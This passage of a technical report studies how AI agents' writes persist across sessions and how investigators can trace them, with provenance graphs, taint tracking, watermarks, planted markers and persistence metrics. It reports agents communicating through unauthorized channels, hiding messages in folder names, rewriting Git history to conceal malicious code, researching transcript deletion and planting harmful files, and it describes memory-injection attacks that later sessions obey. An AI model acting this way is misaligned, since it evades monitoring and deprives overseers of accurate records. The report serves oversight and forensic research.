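The messages were on GitHub's servers, and only the two ends of the route were on AISI's machines. A system-call log on one machine would show data leaving over a network connection, and a log on another would show data arriving. Agent-Warden does not follow network connections, so its marks would stop at the first machine. An investigator could add GitHub to the graph as a single node, but then every run that downloaded a tool from GitHub would count as exposed to every run that had already sent anything there.

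AISI reconstructed the events from the agents' transcripts, using automated scanning and expert reading. According to Pignati, the review covered all 122 runs and more than 212,000 messages. Transcripts contain the text each agent sent and received, so an investigator can match a message in one run with the same message in another. GitHub's public pages were a second record until AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left there. AISI's general security monitoring raised the first alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

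The three runs depended on the first run for the account, which the first agent had created. To find out whether the notes also helped with the challenge, an investigator would need to repeat the three runs without them.

### Folder names and missing files

A tracker can also miss a route because it ignores a certain kind of event. In another incident that summer, OpenAI found that its agents "communicated through unauthorized channels". According to Steptoe's account, agents in training left notes for one another in an internal service that fetched software packages. OpenAI cleared this message board and resumed training on 6 July. Two days later, a model rebuilt it out of folders, using the folders' names as the messages.

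BackTracker's graph leaves out directory listings. A folder name can hold a whole sentence, though, and an agent that lists the directory reads that sentence even if the folders are empty and no file has changed.

Missing files cause a similar problem. If session 1 deletes the checklist about failing test reports, session 4 may look for it, get an error and carry on without it. The error affects what session 4 does, but Agent-Warden draws an edge only when a read succeeds. A log could include deletions and failed reads, but this would add many irrelevant edges, because ordinary programs often look for files in several places before they find them.

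### People and other machines

People also carry data between sessions. A developer might copy session 1's advice about the flaky test from a chat window and paste it into a session on another computer. The harness there would log the advice as the user's own message, without its session label. A system that trusts whatever the user types would also give the advice more authority than it had before.

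A harness that kept everything its agents wrote could recognise an exact copy and restore the label. It would probably not recognise the advice if the developer read it, believed it and later typed it in different words. In the six-session example, session 6 is unrelated to session 1 by assumption. In a real project, the person who started session 6 might have heard from a colleague that the test was flaky.

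Ordinary programs on other machines can extend a route too. During the AISI incident, an agent put a harmful file in 145 GitHub projects. The Hacker News reports that the file then ran in at least 53 containers (isolated environments) belonging to Dependabot, the GitHub service that automatically updates the software a project relies on. The file ran on GitHub's machines, so no system-call log at AISI could have recorded it.

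The same gap can occur in harmless work. If the script that copies release.yml ran on a company's build server, the system-call log on the agents' machine would not record the copying, so it would not show the path to sessions 3 and 4.

### Several sessions behind one account

Even a complete log of GitHub's activity would name accounts, not sessions. Suppose runs A and B use the same account, X:

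```
10:00   run A, account X    creates plan.md
11:00   run B, account X    adds a line to plan.md
12:00   run C, account Y    reads plan.md
```

If an investigator assumes that X always means run A, the graph has a path from A to C but none from B to C, even though C may have acted on B's line. Treating every run that ever used X as a possible writer restores the missing path but also adds false ones. Comparing the times in GitHub's log with each run's transcript works better, provided the clocks agree and the runs did not write at almost the same moment.

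AISI ran many of its tests at the same time, and the agent that created the shared account wrote its README for the other agents using it, so data could flow both ways between two runs. If all the sessions overlap, there are twice as many possible pairs of source and recipient as when they run in sequence. For 122 runs, that is up to 14,762 pairs. An investigator who orders runs by start time and looks only for effects on later runs could miss half of these pairs.

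### Altered and incomplete records

During the AISI incident, an agent proposed malicious code to a real software project. After a bystander publicly warned about the code, the agent replaced the history of its branch, which contained the code. A Git branch is a pointer to the latest commit in a chain, in which each commit refers to the one before it. Replacing the history points the branch to a different chain. Anyone who downloads only that branch afterwards gets the new chain with no sign of the old one, although earlier copies and the agent's transcript may still contain the original.

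Entries can also be missing because a system never saved them. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wiki pages by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The investigators rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, but a few pages are lost. One wiki guaranteed to save an edit only if it was longer than 64 characters, so a 25-character instruction such as "skip the integration test" might not have been saved.

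Investigators may also receive only part of a record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how OpenAI agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR noted in an earlier version of its report that its transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set. The agents had also researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts.

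Even a full set of transcripts can omit part of what a model was working with. AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may not reflect everything the models considered. Agents on long runs also compact their context, which Pignati notes can turn a suspicion into a false certainty. For example, compaction might shorten "an earlier note says the test may be flaky" to "the test is flaky", losing both the doubt and the source. An investigator would then need the text from before the compaction to trace the claim.

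### A preference passed on through numbers

Folder names and wiki posts at least contain words that an investigator can recognise. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. The main experiment had four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers.
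2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
3. They trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student named owls about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Language models that examined the numbers could not reliably detect the trait. Training on the numbers passed the trait to the student, but putting them in a model's context window did not.

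The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by JΔ. If the student takes a small step towards imitating those outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results shows whether they point the same way:

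```
Δ · (JᵀJΔ)  =  |JΔ|²  ≥  0
```

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs were about. Take two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and Δ = (3, −1). The teacher's output shifts by 3 − 2 = 1, the student moves in the direction (1, 2), and the product of that direction and Δ is 3 − 2 = 1. A student with different starting weights has a different J. If its J were (−1, 1), a step to raise its output would give a product of −3 − 1 = −4, so the student would move away from the teacher. The calculation applies to very small steps and doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

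*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that subliminal learning appeared reliably when Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's interface. They also found it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in Gemma-3-4B-it, and also found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. OpenAI does not disclose how its interface trains models, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models. LoRA can't explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found a version of the effect in a small image classifier they trained without LoRA.

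Comparing the owl numbers with the student's answers would reveal no shared wording or meaning, so every similarity test would miss the connection. A record of files would still show it:

```
teacher's session -> numbers file -> training job -> weights -> later sessions
```

The record would mark every session that used the trained model, including sessions in which owls never came up. This route also requires someone to train a model on the data, because an agent doesn't change its weights by reading such numbers in its notes.

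Information can also pass unnoticed without training. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes how a model can carry state in its outputs and recover it when it receives them as input. Comparing the visible meaning of the texts may not reveal what passed between two sessions. A file record would still show exposure if the output returned through a file, but not if a person pasted it into a new session.

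### Agent-written text in training data

Posts, code and notes that agents put on public websites can become training data for later models. A company may also train on its own agents' transcripts. Text from one session can then affect a later session that never opens a file containing it.

According to Steptoe, the OpenAI model that rebuilt the message board out of folders had been in training while the original board existed. It may have learned the practice then or thought of it independently. A graph of the later session's reads and writes would not distinguish the two explanations, but giving the same task to a similar model trained without access to the board would help.

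Watermarks can provide evidence that agent-written text reached a model through training. One common method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of this preference for green tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected the preference even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The probability of such a result arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

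Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and a later model produces 5,150 green tokens out of 10,000. The excess in standard deviations is:

```
z = (5,150 − 5,000) / √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 150 / 50 = 3
```

An excess this large has a probability of about 0.13% if the model never trained on watermarked text. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so an investigator has to remove repeated passages first. The prompts must also contain no watermarked text, because the model may copy its pattern.

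If all the agents' sessions shared one key, the result would show that some of their text probably entered the training data, but not which session wrote it. An investigator could give each session its own key, but with 335 sessions the test would need to be stricter to avoid false positives. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by 335 gives about 0.015%, which requires a z of roughly 3.6. A model with the same 1.5-point excess would reach that z after about 14,500 tokens on average. But one session's text might be a tiny part of the training data, so the excess could be smaller. If it were a tenth as large, the test would need 100 times as many tokens, or about 1.45 million.

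A positive result does not show that the watermarked text caused any particular behaviour. Testing that would require training another model without the text. A negative result is also weak evidence, because rewording can remove a watermark and a small amount of text may leave no measurable preference in the model. The method cannot detect text that was never watermarked.

### Records outside the agent's reach

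The best protection against altered records is to send each log entry immediately to a system that the agent cannot write to. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends considering whether agents need write access to systems that may later become evidence and, if they do, whether independent, unalterable logs are available. Hugging Face used its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions from the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Because AISI had kept older transcripts, it could scan about 40,000 earlier runs and almost four million messages after it discovered the incident.

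Signed logs like MemLineage's can reveal that someone changed an entry, but they can't recover a read that was never logged. A log at the network boundary might record that an agent contacted GitHub but not the text it read there, because the connection is encrypted. Keeping the harness's transcript on a separate system solves that problem for the agents' own tool calls, but not for scripts, people or another company's machines.

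### Fewer places to write

A harness can also close routes instead of recording them. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in those tests. By October 2026, AISI (2026) had done extensive work on isolation and monitoring.

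The graph has fewer boundaries to cover when agents can write to fewer places. A harness can go further by starting each session from a clean copy of the workspace and passing on only approved files. But agents keep notes for later sessions to use, and every approved file is still a route between sessions.

Agents can also write to a service that seems to need no protection. OpenAI's training sandboxes had a single link to the outside, the service that fetched packages, and the agents used it for their message board. Closing technical routes does not affect what people remember or text already in a model's weights.

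### Planted markers as a coverage test

An investigator can estimate how many routes the graph misses by planting harmless markers, like the random strings that NeuroTaint appends to its sources. The test would work as follows:

1. Put a different random string in each place where session 1 can write, such as a notes file, a memory entry and a message on an outside service.
2. Let later sessions work normally, then search everything that entered their context windows for the strings.
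3. For each string that arrived, check whether the graph contains a path from the place where it started to the session where it turned up.

The graph's coverage is the share of arrivals for which it has a recorded path. If 40 markers arrive and the graph has paths for 34 of them, the coverage is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 94%. An investigator should report coverage separately for each kind of route, because the average can hide a serious gap. For example, if 30 of the 40 markers travelled through local files and the graph recorded all 30 paths, it recorded only 4 of the other 10.

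Coverage also shows how much a missing path should lower an investigator's suspicion. Suppose there was a 30% chance, before anyone looked at the graph, that session 1's data reached a certain later session. If the graph records 85% of real routes and never shows a false one, the chance that the data arrived despite the missing path is:

```
(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70)  ≈  6%
```

If the graph shows false paths to half of the sessions that the data never reached, fewer unexposed sessions lack a path. The 0.70 in the formula becomes 0.35, and the result rises to about 11%.

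These figures apply only to routes like those the markers took. A random string survives copying and pasting, but an agent that summarises its notes will probably drop it, and a person who retells the advice certainly will. The test also misses folder names unless someone plants markers in them too. An agent may notice an odd string and treat the file differently, which would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

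Markers can also occasionally reveal that text reached a later model through training. If the model can complete a long random string given only its first half, text containing the string was almost certainly in its training data. If it can't, the text may still have been there, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. The test would also miss a student model that acquired a preference for owls from a teacher model's numbers, because the filter in that experiment would have removed any marker containing letters.

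## Measuring persistence: formulas, errors and costs

A coverage test shows how many routes a graph misses, but not how long one session's writes keep affecting later sessions. Measuring that requires separate figures for exposure, carry-over and dependence, because a session can score high on one and zero on another.

### Three measures and a distance

Let s be the session under investigation and s + k the session k places after it, so s + 1 is the next session.

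```
E(s, k) = 1 if a recorded path leads from s to s + k, otherwise 0
C(s, k) = 1 if the output of s + k contains content from s, otherwise 0
D(s, k) = P(decision in s + k, with the writes of s)
          − P(decision in s + k, without them)
```

For one source session, averaging over all later sessions gives three figures: the share of later sessions exposed to it, the share whose output carries its content, and the average change in a chosen decision when the source session's writes are removed. Averaging over many source sessions at the same distance k gives the curves E(k), C(k) and D(k).

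In the six-session example, a suitable decision is whether a session treats the integration test as unnecessary. Session 2 does so by leaving the test out, session 3 by saving its sentence about releases, and session 4 by ignoring the test report.

| Session | k | Exposed to session 1 | Carries its content | Change in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
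| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 80% | 40% | 60 points |

Session 3's sentence counts as carry-over because it rewords the advice to skip the test, although it claims more than the note did. A stricter judge might score it zero, which would halve the carry-over figure.

The choice of which decision to measure matters because an agent can change its behaviour and still finish its task. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, compared 2,000 runs that started with a clean tool registry to 4,000 runs in which the registry could carry state over. Behaviour shifted by about 5% on average, but the success rate stayed between 74.4% and 74.7% in every group.

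*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) tests whether an outsider's instruction, saved to memory in one session, changes a decision in a later one. In 55.7% of cases where the agent had saved an instruction hidden in outside content, it followed the instruction, finished the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. Measuring only task success would miss these cases. The 55.7% is an average over four combinations of agent and model.

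### How the curves can behave

If all sessions share a notes file, E(k) stays at 1. If the notes are spread over several files, E(k) rises towards 1 as more files become marked. It falls only if later sessions stop using the affected files and everything derived from them.

C(k) usually falls as agents reword the text in each session, but stays level if a sentence is in an instruction file that the harness inserts on every turn. It can also rise. Wang gave false or manipulative content to the first of four agents working in sequence, all running on GPT-4o mini with separate contexts. The content appeared in the first agent's output in 40 of 100 runs, the second's in 47, the third's in 72 and the fourth's in 75. Checking only the first agent's output would have underestimated how far the content spread.

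D(k) can fall, stay level, or remain at zero until a later task makes the old data relevant. It can also be negative, for example if a note warns against a mistake and later sessions make that mistake less often. If half the notes raise the chance of a decision by 30 percentage points and the other half lower it by 30, the average is zero even though every note had an effect. Increases and decreases therefore need separate figures.

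### Half-life

The half-life of a measure M is the smallest number of further sessions h after which it is at most half its initial value and stays there:

```
M(k) ≤ M(1) / 2    for every k ≥ 1 + h
```

In the example, the half-life is four sessions for exposure, two for carry-over and three for dependence. But dependence drops to zero at session 5 because the only task in that session was to fix a typo. If the task had been to publish a release, the agent might have left the test out too. A half-life measured during ordinary work therefore reflects both the fading of old data and changes in the tasks.

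A dormant memory causes a more serious problem. Suppose session 1 saves a server's address, and no session needs it until session 201. D(k) is zero for 199 sessions and then jumps to 1. The half-life is undefined because the curve starts at zero. If the investigator averages this memory with 99 others whose effects halve every three sessions, the averaged curve will appear to have a half-life of about three sessions, and the late effect will add only one percentage point at k = 200.

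Summing D(k) over all distances avoids part of this problem, because the sum is the expected number of later decisions changed. The dormant memory scores 1. A note whose effect starts at 40 percentage points and halves every three sessions scores 0.40 / (1 − 2^(−1/3)), or about 1.9. The investigator should also report the greatest distance at which any effect appeared, since neither the sum nor the half-life shows it.

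### The same task after zero, two and four sessions

Wang, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of distance from that of the task by giving agents the same task at different distances. An agent running in Claude Code first read an instruction to favour a certain option in later rankings, then worked through four ordinary sessions on unrelated records. The researchers copied its memory after zero, two and four of these sessions and gave each copy to a new session with an identical ranking task. Using copies prevented earlier rankings from affecting later ones. Only the agent's own memory passed between sessions, without the conversation history or the original text.

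They ran 120 cases with each of two models:

| Unrelated sessions in between | GPT-5: instruction in memory | GPT-5: instruction followed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: instruction in memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash: instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42 | 48 | 30 |
| 2 | 56 | 39 | 44 | 27 |
| 4 | 52 | 36 | 40 | 24 |

If the number following the instruction falls by the same proportion with each session, the half-life is

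```
GPT-5:             4 × ln 2 / ln(42 / 36)  ≈  18 sessions
Gemini 2.5 Flash:  4 × ln 2 / ln(30 / 24)  ≈  12 sessions
```

Both figures extrapolate well beyond the four sessions tested, and the decline itself is uncertain. For each model, nine cases that followed the instruction at first no longer did so after four sessions, and three changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if distance had no effect. The cases also share twelve business settings, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

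The three cases that changed the other way resemble dormant memories because, according to the counts, the agent saved the instruction at the start of each but did not follow it until later. The changes could also be random variation, since each case ran only once at each distance.

The distance test had no control group of agents that hadn't seen the instruction, so it does not measure D(k) directly. If 10% of agents would have put that option first without the instruction, the half-life for GPT-5 would be 12 sessions instead of 18. The unrelated sessions also included no requests to correct or delete anything, whereas people working on a real project revise their notes.

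A separate test with Claude Haiku 5.5 did include a control. The agent saw a web page with an image containing an instruction to remember to rank a certain seller first, and was given a ranking task in the next session. All 240 agents were exposed to the instruction, 52.5% saved it, and 40.0% followed it. Among agents that saw a clean image, 2.5% ranked the same seller first, so the dependence, which is the difference between these two rates, was 37.5 percentage points.

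### Some content fades and some appears late

Wang tested whether persistence depends on the kind of content. All 20 models in the main comparison adopted injected content, at rates from 20% to 100%, but the persistence tests covered only four. Wang measured persistence in turns within one conversation, so the results show how long a model keeps following text it has already received, not whether a memory survives from one session to the next.

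The four kinds of content were false facts, preferences (such as always recommending Python), personas (such as talking like a pirate), and instructions that override the rules. The table shows how many of five runs displayed the injected behaviour at the start and after 20 turns. The two Qwen2.5-coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, gave the same results.

| Content | Each Qwen2.5-coder model | GPT-4o mini |
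|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Persona | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |

Only preferences lasted in all three models. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, also kept following preferences in all ten runs over ten turns, and it rejected the false fact throughout. A model can check a false fact against its training, but it has nothing to check a preference against. This may explain why two of the models corrected the fact, but not why both Qwen models came to accept it.

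In three of the twelve combinations of model and content, the behaviour was absent at the start and present in all five runs at the end, so a test immediately after the injection would have missed it. Wang did not calculate half-lives because nearly every result was zero or five out of five, which left no gradual decline to fit. Even a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. All four models are also small or old by current standards.

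The abstract on the conference website gives an earlier version of these findings, that models correct false facts and that personas never fade. The full paper withdraws both as general claims.

### Mistakes that agents store for themselves

Mistakes can persist in memory without an attacker. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that write lessons from their own past runs. It describes a cycle in which a wrong lesson leads an agent to act wrongly, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent later derives a new lesson with the same error. Deleting the first lesson doesn't remove the record or the second lesson.

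The tests placed agents in a simulated household, an online shop and school science experiments. Over ten rounds, each agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. After each round, it attempted a separate set of tasks with its memory frozen. One design kept the raw records and wrote guidance for each task, discarding the guidance afterwards. A variant stored the guidance for later tasks.

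| Model and tasks | Success with guidance discarded | Success with guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This measures how task success depends on all stored guidance together, not on any one session. It shows that keeping the guidance lowered task success in these settings, but not that errors were copied from one lesson to the next.

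To look for evidence of copying, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a lesson if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than lessons without one, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. They present this as an association. Difficult tasks might lead agents to retrieve the same lessons repeatedly, making ancestor and descendant both look harmful when neither is. The results also don't include the number of lessons in each group.

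They split the chance that one round of writing adds another flagged descendant to the memory into three factors. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new lesson have a flagged ancestor, α the chance that the new lesson is then flagged, and η the chance that the agent stores it:

```
P(new flagged descendant in memory) = q × α × η
```

With invented values of 40%, 50% and 80%, the result is 16%. The formula suggests that an operator can intervene in three places, by keeping affected records out of the input, improving how the agent writes lessons, or checking lessons before storing them. In one test of the last option, having GPT-5.5 filter new lessons raised success in the shop from 38.7% to 46.0%.

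This cycle makes the half-life of a single entry a misleading measure of persistence. If an operator deletes every lesson after ten sessions but agents keep deriving the same error from old records, the error outlasts each copy. A session label that new lessons inherit would link the copies.

### How detector errors distort the figures

An investigator usually learns C(k) from a detector that makes mistakes. On TaintBench, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of flows and raised a false alarm in 8% of the scenarios without one. Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a flow, but in real work the share may be far smaller. If the true share is p, the recall r and the false-alarm rate a, then

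```
share flagged:  f = r × p + a × (1 − p)
precision:      r × p / f
```

| True share of cases with a flow | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.8% | 92% |
| 20% | 25.1% | 75% |
| 5% | 12.3% | 38% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 11% |

Solving the first formula for p gives a corrected estimate. If the detector flags 12% of decisions,

```
p = (f − a) / (r − a) = (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.935 − 0.08) ≈ 4.7%
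```

The correction improves the overall estimate but does not show which flags are wrong. It also magnifies sampling error. If the 12% comes from 500 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected share runs from about 1.3% to 8.0%, even if the error rates are known exactly.

The calculation assumes that the benchmark's error rates apply to the investigator's own agents, which is doubtful. In Cai and colleagues' results, the false-alarm rate was below 1% in ordinary scenarios but 100% when the source and output shared a topic. The corrected share is about 12% if all the investigator's cases without a flow are ordinary, but about 2% if the source and output share a topic in one in ten of them. Recall also varies. NeuroTaint found only seven of ten flows in scenarios built on Mem0, a widely used memory store.

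Checking a random sample from the investigator's own logs avoids this assumption. If 12% of cases are flagged, and a person confirms 40 of 100 flagged cases and finds one missed flow among 100 unflagged ones, the estimated share is 0.12 × 0.40 + 0.88 × 0.01, or about 5.7%. This method works for carry-over, which a person can judge by comparing texts, but not for dependence.

A second reviewer can remove many false alarms. When Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 cases that NeuroTaint flagged, Claude rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 true flows. The review classified flows by whether they were unsafe, so tracing an agent's harmless but mistaken notes would require a different criterion.

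Errors can also change the shape of a curve:

- False alarms put a floor under it. If the true share falls from 40% to 2.5% over four sessions, a detector with NeuroTaint's rates reports a fall from 42% to 10%. The content seems to last longer than it does.
- Missed links make it fall too fast. If half of all later sessions carry the content at every distance, but a tracker recognises only 88% of links at each step, the measured share halves about every 5.4 sessions although nothing has faded.
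- Corrections can look like carry-over. A session that writes "the capital is not Lyon" repeats the false claim in order to reject it. In Wang's tests, a keyword detector wrongly flagged 83% of such cases about facts.

Rerun results vary by chance. With 20 runs in each group and a decision that occurs half the time, two identical groups will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Averaging the absolute differences would therefore show a large effect where none exists. Comparing two groups that both keep the writes of s shows how much of the result is noise.

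### What each method costs

| Method | What it measures | Cost while the agent works | Cost of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording in the kernel | Exposure | 0.2% to 3.5% more running time with Agent-Warden | A search of the log or graph |
| Tracking labels | Exposure, more narrowly | About 0.2 ms per memory write for MemLineage; 2.7 to 2.8 times the tokens for CaMeL | Looking up the label |
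| Judging models | Carry-over, or a prediction of dependence | None | 457 tokens per call for NeuroTaint's judge; about 13 seconds and four cents per comparison for a large model |
| Reruns | Dependence | Saving copies of the workspace | 398 replays to detect a change from 10% to 20% |

The figures come from different workloads and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Using a large model to judge all 55,945 pairs of sessions on the Agents of Chaos dashboard would cost about $2,200 and take more than eight days if the comparisons were made one at a time. Testing all the pairs by rerunning them would take at least 22 million runs.

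Measuring an average effect takes far fewer replays than testing every pair. An investigator can pick 199 pairs of sessions at random for each distance and replay each pair once with the earlier session's writes and once without. For distances of one, three and five sessions, that makes 398 × (1 + 3 + 5) = 3,582 sessions. This estimates how much sessions affect later ones on average, but not which session caused a particular mistake. The random sample would probably also miss the dormant server address, so the investigator should add the sessions that retrieved very old memories.

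Short artificial tasks make such experiments affordable. Wang, Feng and colleagues spent about $600 on model access for their whole study, which included 1,920 sessions for the distance test alone. Replaying real sessions would cost more, since some on the dashboard ran to more than a thousand turns.

### Recording without refusing

The loss of task success in published defences is a poor guide to how much measurement alone would reduce it. *SPA* completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's original tasks without its flow rules but 29.0% with them, mainly because the rules rejected plans. A system that only measures persistence can let those plans run and save the labels. Blocking an action would also cut short the chain that the investigator wants to follow.

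Taint tracking has drawbacks even without refusals. CaMeL's precise labels depend on its restricted design, so an investigator who wants them has to change how the agent works with its notes. That may change what the agent writes and reads, and therefore the persistence being measured. Labelling the agent's whole context avoids this problem but marks too much data as tainted.

### Storage, retention and privacy

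Session labels take little space. A year of work at the dashboard's rate would produce about 5,500 sessions. With two labelled writes per session and one bit in each label for every earlier session, the labels would total less than 4 megabytes. System-call logs are far larger. BackTracker produced 1.2 gigabytes a day under its heaviest load, which would come to about 440 gigabytes over a year. A session that fills a million-token context window adds roughly 4 megabytes of text, and reruns also need copies of the workspace.

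The three measures require different records. Exposure requires only event times and the identities of sessions and files, while carry-over requires the text itself. Dependence requires a rerun with the same workspace, later tasks and model, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

The transcript retention period limits how many sessions apart an investigator can measure carry-over. If an operator runs 15 sessions a day and deletes transcripts after 30 days, the investigator can't measure carry-over beyond about 450 sessions. If a memory first matters 45 days after it was written, the investigator will have its session label but no source text to compare it with.

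Keeping a full record is risky because it gathers in one place whatever the agents read, including private e-mails, customer data and passwords. If a user asks an agent to forget something, deleting it from the agent's memory leaves the same text in the log. Removing it there is harder, because a log that agents cannot alter is usually also difficult for its owner to edit.

An operator can keep labels and hashes long after deleting the text. Plain hashes don't protect short items such as phone numbers, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The operator can also keep full records for only a sample of the work, which is enough to estimate averages. The sample should consist of unbroken stretches of sessions. If the operator kept each session independently with a probability of 5%, the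 chance of keeping all six sessions in the example chain would be about 1 in 64 million.
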